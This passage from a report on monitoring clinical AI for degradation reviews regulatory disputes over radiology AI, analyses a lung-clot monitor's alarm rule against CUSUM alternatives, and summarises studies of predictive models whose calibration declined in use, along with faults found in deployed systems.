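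In Great Britain, separate regulations in force since June 2025 also require manufacturers to run a surveillance system and report serious incidents. Hospitals' responsibilities are set out largely in guidance, such as the Royal College's, the evidence standards of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, and BS 30440, a British standard for healthcare AI. According to the interview study, such frameworks say that monitoring is important but seldom explain how to do it in a working department.

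### Makers or hospitals

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes radiology AI, asked the FDA to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage products from premarket review. Only manufacturers that already had a clearance for a similar product would qualify, and in return they would have to monitor performance actively, disclose more and train users. The company, which had a commercial interest in the exemption, argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that the United States faces a shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and it blames regulation for keeping AI from helping.

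The FDA denied the 510(k) exemption request for radiology AI devices on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable device performance, the risk of false results and the limitations of postmarket monitoring. The agency also doubted that a company's earlier clearance showed it could develop its next product well. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency pointed manufacturers to predetermined change control plans, the route the Vent.io team took.

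There are good reasons to make manufacturers do the monitoring. They know when the software changes, can compare many hospitals, earn money from the product and are the only ones who can repair it. A hospital that finds a fault in a vendor's AI is doing unpaid quality control for that vendor. Two of the interviewed radiologists thought hospitals should receive something in return, such as a discount or paid research time.

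But a manufacturer's monitoring depends on labels that only hospitals have. ACR's outgoing informatics chair made this point while the petition was pending, warning that much of the promised work would fall on the radiologists who use the products. Manufacturers also have a reason to prefer favourable results, and one interviewee said that users could not leave vendors "to mark their own homework". Most of the radiologists wanted shared responsibility, and several gave the hospital the larger share because it owes the patient a duty of care. Only the hospital can see when a scanner is new, a protocol has changed or a department has stopped reading unflagged scans carefully.

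In its comments on the petition, ACR argues for accrediting each practice's management of AI, much as it already accredits imaging equipment. This would turn some of today's advice into requirements for hospitals, and ACR would benefit because it sells the registry. Accreditation would be hardest on small hospitals unless vendors had to supply scores, version notices and failed cases as part of the product, leaving hospitals only to read scans and decide when to stop using the AI.

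## How well combined systems catch degradation

Many papers on clinical AI recommend monitoring, but very few test whether a monitoring system notices when a model gets worse.

### What would count as evidence

To test convincingly whether a combined system catches degradation, investigators need to know the date and size of the change, fix the alarm threshold in advance, and measure both the delay before the alarm and the number of false alarms. To justify the cost of a combined system, they also need to compare it with automation alone or expert review alone.

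An alarm is hard to interpret when there is no known change to compare it with, as with the four alarms that Luis and colleagues recorded in their chest X-ray monitor. Investigators can create a known change by planting a fault in stored data, for example by turning a random 3% of the AI's negative answers into positive ones. They then know the fault's exact date and size, but real faults, unlike these random errors, tend to cluster in one scanner or one type of patient. Investigators can instead use a real event such as a scanner upgrade, but experts then have to re-read scans to measure how much the accuracy changed.

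False alarms matter as much as detection delay, because a monitor that raised an alarm every week would catch every fault within a week. By the rule of thumb used earlier for label extractors, a monitor has to run for about three years without a false alarm to show that they occur no more than once a year. Estimating the detection rate also takes many planted faults, because a monitor that caught ten out of ten could still miss one in four.

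### A lung-clot monitor with all three parts

One study, summarized in a publication by the manufacturer Aidoc, combines automated comparison, expert review and an alarm rule. It covered 11,999 CT scans of the lung arteries from April 2023 to June 2024. A language model classified each radiology report, and the investigators compared the result with that of a commercial clot detector already in use. Radiologists reviewed the discrepancies. The investigators defined drift as a discrepancy rate that stayed above a 95% confidence limit for seven days in a row.

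| | Scans |
|---|---|
| All scans | 11,999 |
| Scans with a clot | 1,285 (10.7%) |
| AI and report disagree | 373 (3.1%) |
| AI flagged a clot, report negative | 111 |
| Report positive, AI did not flag (by subtraction) | 262 |
| Alerts sent because the radiologist had not engaged with the AI's result | 29 |
| Additional clots confirmed after an alert | 4 |

The four additional clots were ones the AI had detected and radiologists had missed, so they are not evidence that the monitor can detect a decline in the AI's performance. Finding them still benefited four patients, and 29 alerts in 15 months is a light workload.

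The 262 unflagged clots are a better guide to the AI's performance. If the 1,285 clots are those that the language model found in the reports, the detector's apparent sensitivity was about 80%. Dapamede and colleagues, using automation alone, measured almost the same figure for a clot detector at Emory. Aidoc does not report how many of the 373 discrepancies were errors by the AI, the radiologist or the label extractor. The summary also describes no review of the other 11,626 scans, so any clots that both the AI and the radiologist missed stayed hidden.

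A 2% to 3% decline in the AI's specificity produced a two- to threefold rise in discrepancies, "detectable within approximately three weeks". The decline was probably simulated. Aidoc gives no date, cause or repair for it, and a range of declines suggests a calculation more than a single event. If so, the study involved a known change and gives no evidence that the monitor ever caught a real decline.

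The reported rise is also hard to reproduce. Losing 2 to 3 percentage points of specificity across the 10,714 scans without a clot would add 214 to 321 false alarms over the whole period. Total discrepancies would rise from 373 to between 587 and 694, a factor of 1.6 to 1.9. Scans that the AI flagged and the report called negative would rise from 111 to between 325 and 432, a factor of 2.9 to 3.9. The published figure lies between these two ranges of factors, so it may come from a different baseline.

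### Can the seven-day rule work?

The investigators had about 26 scans and 0.8 discrepancies a day. At that rate, about 44% of ordinary days would have no discrepancies, and one such day breaks a run of seven. Whether the rule is usable depends on what the 95% limit describes.

It could be the range within which a single day's rate should fall. With 26 scans, that range extends to nearly 10%, so a day exceeds it only with three or more discrepancies. It could also be the margin of error around the long-run average of 3.1%, which extends only to 3.4%. One discrepancy in 26 scans is 3.8%, so any day with a discrepancy would then count. The table shows the average wait for seven such days in a row, assuming 26 scans every day and independent errors:

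| What the limit describes | Discrepancies needed each day | Nothing changed | Discrepancies doubled | Discrepancies tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single day's rate | 3 or more | Millions of years | About 120 years | About 18 months |
| The long-run average | 1 or more | About 4 months | 18 days | 10 days |

The rule would be useless with the wide limit. The narrow limit fits the reported three weeks quite well, but it would also raise a false alarm about three times a year. If discrepancies rose by only 1.6 to 1.9 times, as the reconstruction above suggests, the average wait would be 21 to 31 days.

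Smoothing could also explain the three weeks, although Aidoc does not mention using any. A seven-day running total would normally average 5.7 discrepancies, with an upper limit of about 10. If discrepancies tripled, the total would typically pass the limit on the fourth day, and the alarm would follow about a week later. If they doubled, the total would hover around the limit, and the alarm could take several weeks.

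A CUSUM would be better in any case. It would detect a doubling in roughly eight days instead of 18 if set to give a false alarm about every four months, like the narrow limit. A quiet day lowers a CUSUM only slightly, but it restarts the count under the seven-day rule.

The rule can also fail when radiologists change how they use the AI. In the lung-clot study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's flags by the second year. A hospital that set its limit from first-year data would expect 2.5 times as many rejected flags as it got in the second year. The AI's false alarms could then more than double before rejections returned to their first-year level, and the monitor would not issue an alert during that rise.

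### Four models that got worse in use

Real degradation is better documented than its detection. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organisation deployed them. Three predict future events and one supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics. Nobody retrained the models or changed their cut-offs during follow-up.

| Model | Label delay | AUC in validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope in validation, first six months, later |
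|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1 to 3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 3 to 14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 2 to 8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: adverse outcome within 30 days, from CT or MRI | 7 to 30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The calibration slope compares predicted risks with actual outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. By the later period, Model A had a calibration intercept of −0.36, where 0 is ideal. If the slope and intercept come from the same fitted curve, patients given a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%, and those given 5% had an actual risk of about 8%. A ward that acts on every score above a fixed cut-off would be acting on the wrong patients, even though the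 AUC had fallen only from 0.82 to 0.78.

In the first three months, the four models' calibration slopes were already 0.08 below their validation values on average, while the AUC was only 0.01 lower. Over the first nine months, the differences were 0.14 and 0.03. Part of the initial gap could have existed from the first day, because validation data rarely match live data exactly. The further decline after six months is stronger evidence that performance changed over time.

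Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before the AUC does. That holds for Models A and B but less well for Model D, the only one that uses images. Its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the margin of error for its calibration slope still included 1. Many imaging products also report only a yes or no, so a hospital has no predicted risks to check for calibration.

The signals associated with the decline were mostly problems with the input data. In Models A and B, vital signs, laboratory results and nursing notes were increasingly missing when the model ran. In Model D, the software sometimes failed to extract all the measurements from the images. More missing or late data was associated with a poorer calibration slope, and Kopanitsa also found this association when comparing the signals with calibration one or two intervals later. Changes in patient demographics had almost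 no association with calibration slope. A hospital can count missing inputs when the model runs, without any labels, and can often fix the cause.

This does not yet show that such signals would give useful warning. Missing data increased while calibration declined, and two quantities that both change steadily over time will correlate even if neither causes the other. Kopanitsa's combined model of all four systems includes a term for time, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. He also gives no lead time in weeks and tests no alarm threshold, so the study has no detection delay or false-alarm rate.

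Label delay hid some of the decline, but how much depends on the model. For Model A, labels arrived within three days, a negligible delay in a decline that took months. For Model C, labels could take up to eight weeks, which is a modest delay for a slow decline, but a sudden fault could affect between 7,000 and 10,000 predictions before all their labels had arrived. For Model D, an adverse outcome may become known within a week, but its absence can't be confirmed until 30 days have passed. A hospital that used only the labels already available would therefore overestimate the event rate.

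Some of the apparent decline may reflect successful treatment, the feedback described earlier for sepsis alerts. Model B sends an alert, and ward teams review a list of Model A's high-risk patients. If these actions prevent events, the calibration slope, the intercept and the AUC all fall. Model C does not interrupt anyone, and its performance fell less than that of A or B. Feedback would normally cause a drop at launch, so it could explain a continuing decline only if staff increasingly acted on the scores. Kopanitsa acknowledges the problem but did not model it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues showing that monitoring which allows for this feedback can avoid harmful retraining.

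The study covers anonymised systems at one organisation, so other researchers can't trace the local changes behind the numbers. But it shows that stable software can perform worse for months, which is the kind of decline hybrid monitoring is supposed to detect.

### Faults found in live use

A few reports describe real faults in working systems. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an algorithm that searches radiology reports for follow-up recommendations became less accurate over time, according to Health Imaging's *Addressing 'model drift' to recover AI performance*. The algorithm makes no diagnoses, but it does much the same job as a label extractor used to check a diagnostic AI, which could deteriorate in the same way.

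The table compares how this and other faults came to light:

| System and fault | How it came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography AI: recall rate tripled after an imaging upgrade (Royal College of Radiologists) | The clinical team noticed | New cut-off |
| Lung-nodule AI: counts and sizes changed after an AI update (Royal College of Radiologists) | Staff noticed discrepancies, then ran an audit | Not reported |
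| Mammography AI in London: cut-off too low (Kelly and colleagues) | The team saw a high recall rate during a silent run | New cut-off after about two weeks |
| Report-reading algorithm in Boston: accuracy fell (Health Imaging) | Reassessment | Work to restore performance |
| Kidney model for children: performance fell sharply in its first prospective test (El Arab and colleagues) | Silent trial | Caught before clinicians saw its output |
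| Imaging AI: scans sent to the wrong place and other technical failures (El Arab and colleagues) | Monitoring that included user feedback | New routing rules, troubleshooting and a replacement model |

In both of the Royal College's cases, people noticed the problem before any formal monitoring detected it. This is unsurprising because the faults were so large. The published cases provide little information about subtle faults, which are the ones hospitals most need statistics to detect. None of the published cases includes both a threshold set in advance and a recorded delay between the fault and the alarm.

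The last case in the table, from Cook and colleagues (2026), is the closest to a complete hybrid system in live use. The team tracked how often staff used the AI, whether scans reached it, how the images were acquired, and what users reported. It changed the system in response. The faults it found were mostly in the delivery of scans and the technical set-up, so a chart of sensitivity alone might not have shown them. El Arab and colleagues do not report how quickly the monitoring found each fault, or whether users had complained first.

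In their study of a bleed detector at 37 US practices, Rohren and colleagues also found that false alarms varied with the scanner's manufacturer and with image artefacts. They identified one event that was probably due to automation bias, in which a person defers too readily to software. These findings show that reviewing discrepancies can reveal where a product performs badly, but not that the monitoring system can detect a decline, because a product can perform worse on one make of scanner from the day it is installed.

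Evidence from outside radiology is thinner still. El Arab and colleagues describe a skin-lesion service in which consultants gave a second reading and staff looked for missed disease among patients who came back. The team also investigated the causes of errors and compared software versions. Tracking returning patients can reveal disease that both the AI and the first clinician missed, which a comparison with reports cannot do. Schinkel and colleagues (2023) monitored a model that predicts blood-culture results while hiding its output from clinicians. Performance remained stable even though clinical conditions changed. Such a project can show how often a monitor raises false alarms, but it can't test whether the monitor detects degradation, because none occurred.

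Combined systems have probably detected degradation more often than these reports suggest. Vendors have little reason to publish their products' failures, and a hospital that fixes a cut-off may never write it up. El Arab and colleagues did not systematically search vendor documents, regulatory databases or hospitals' own reports, where such cases are most likely to be. The true number could be several times higher, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from unpublished cases.

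### How much of the evidence is live

The review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) screened 13,329 records published up to November 2023 and included 39. About a third of these were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported testing or using the monitoring method in clinical practice. The review did not count silent runs or simulated deployments on old data as clinical use.

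A hospital that plots sensitivity every month has put a monitoring method into use even if the chart never reveals a fault, so the nine cannot be counted as nine successful detections. Most of the 39 sources relied on familiar measures such as sensitivity, specificity and AUC, and few explained why those measures suited monitoring. The only guideline among them offered little advice on which measures or statistical methods to choose.

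El Arab and colleagues searched up to February 2026 and included 18 studies. The lower number does not mean that research has declined, because they accepted only peer-reviewed empirical work and excluded opinion papers and reviews. They sorted the studies by how close each came to live care:

- Some monitored models in clinical use.
- Others ran a model on current patients without showing clinicians its output.
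- A third group tested methods for detecting drift or updating a model, often by simulation.
- The rest examined either a model's weaknesses before deployment or the way hospitals organise oversight.

The first group contained only a few studies, mostly from radiology and all from high-income settings. El Arab and colleagues warn against treating the five kinds of study as support for the same claim. Researchers can use a simulation to explain why a chart might miss a fault, but not to show that a hospital would respond to the alarm. Live studies can show that monitoring finds problems, though they need a comparison to show that one design works better than another.

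Several of the best-known systems have not been shown to catch degradation. Northwell reviewed disagreements for 18 months but reported accuracy only for the period as a whole. The published test of RADAR measured how well language models label reports. The Ensembled Monitoring Model, described in a Stanford HAI policy brief, estimates confidence in individual answers, and its developers have not tested it on a decline over time.

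### Comparing a hybrid with its parts

None of the studies described here compares a complete hybrid system with automation alone and expert review alone on the same fault. The nearest comparison concerns speed. *How to monitor AI in radiology*, published by deepc, a company that sells an AI platform, describes a brain-imaging product that produced more than 100 findings a case across 100,000 cases. Extracting the answers took three days with the help of a language model, while people doing the same task without it were still working on day 64. This strongly supports automating the extraction, but it doesn't show which method would detect a failing AI first.

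A rough calculation for the example hospital suggests what a proper comparison might find. It compares how three designs would detect a fall in the AI's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, each using a CUSUM set to give a false alarm about once every four and a half years. The first design uses the imperfect label extractor described earlier. In the second, staff also read every report with a positive label and remove the false labels. The third uses no automation, and experts read 221 randomly chosen scans a month, the same number as on the earlier review list.

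| Design | Average delay if radiologists catch the AI's misses | Average delay if shared misses keep the apparent sensitivity unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Automation alone | 8 weeks | Not detected |
| Automation with checked labels | 1 month | Not detected |
| Random expert review alone | 5 months | 5 months |

Checking the labels nearly halves the delay, because false "bleed" labels no longer obscure the AI's real misses. Random review is slow because 221 scans contain only about 11 bleeds. But it is the only design that works when radiologists overlook more bleeds as the AI gets worse, provided the experts find those bleeds themselves. A hospital that combined checked labels with a random audit would get the faster alarm if radiologists did not overlook more bleeds, and would keep some protection if they did.

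These delays are calculated, and a real system could take longer to catch a fault. Staff might take weeks to read the reports, or dismiss an alarm because the previous one was false. To measure delays with staff involved, researchers could plant the same faults in copies of a hospital's stored data and give them to separate teams, each using a different monitoring design. Some copies would need to contain no fault, so that the researchers could also count false alarms.

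There is no evidence on how combined systems affect patient outcomes. Kopanitsa measured only the models' performance, and El Arab and colleagues found no prospective trial of a monitoring system. Mortality would probably be too insensitive to show a benefit. In a study of more than 100,000 scans, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in mortality after the clot detector itself was introduced, and any effect of monitoring it would be smaller.

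The number of patients who leave with unreported disease would be a more sensitive measure. In the earlier example, a doubled miss rate left four more patients a month with an unreported bleed. Finding the fault after one month instead of a year would spare about 44 patients an unreported bleed. But a trial would need to include enough faults, and nobody knows how often they occur. If one hospital in 20 had such a fault each year, a one-year trial with 50 monitored and 50 unmonitored hospitals would include only two or three faults in each group.
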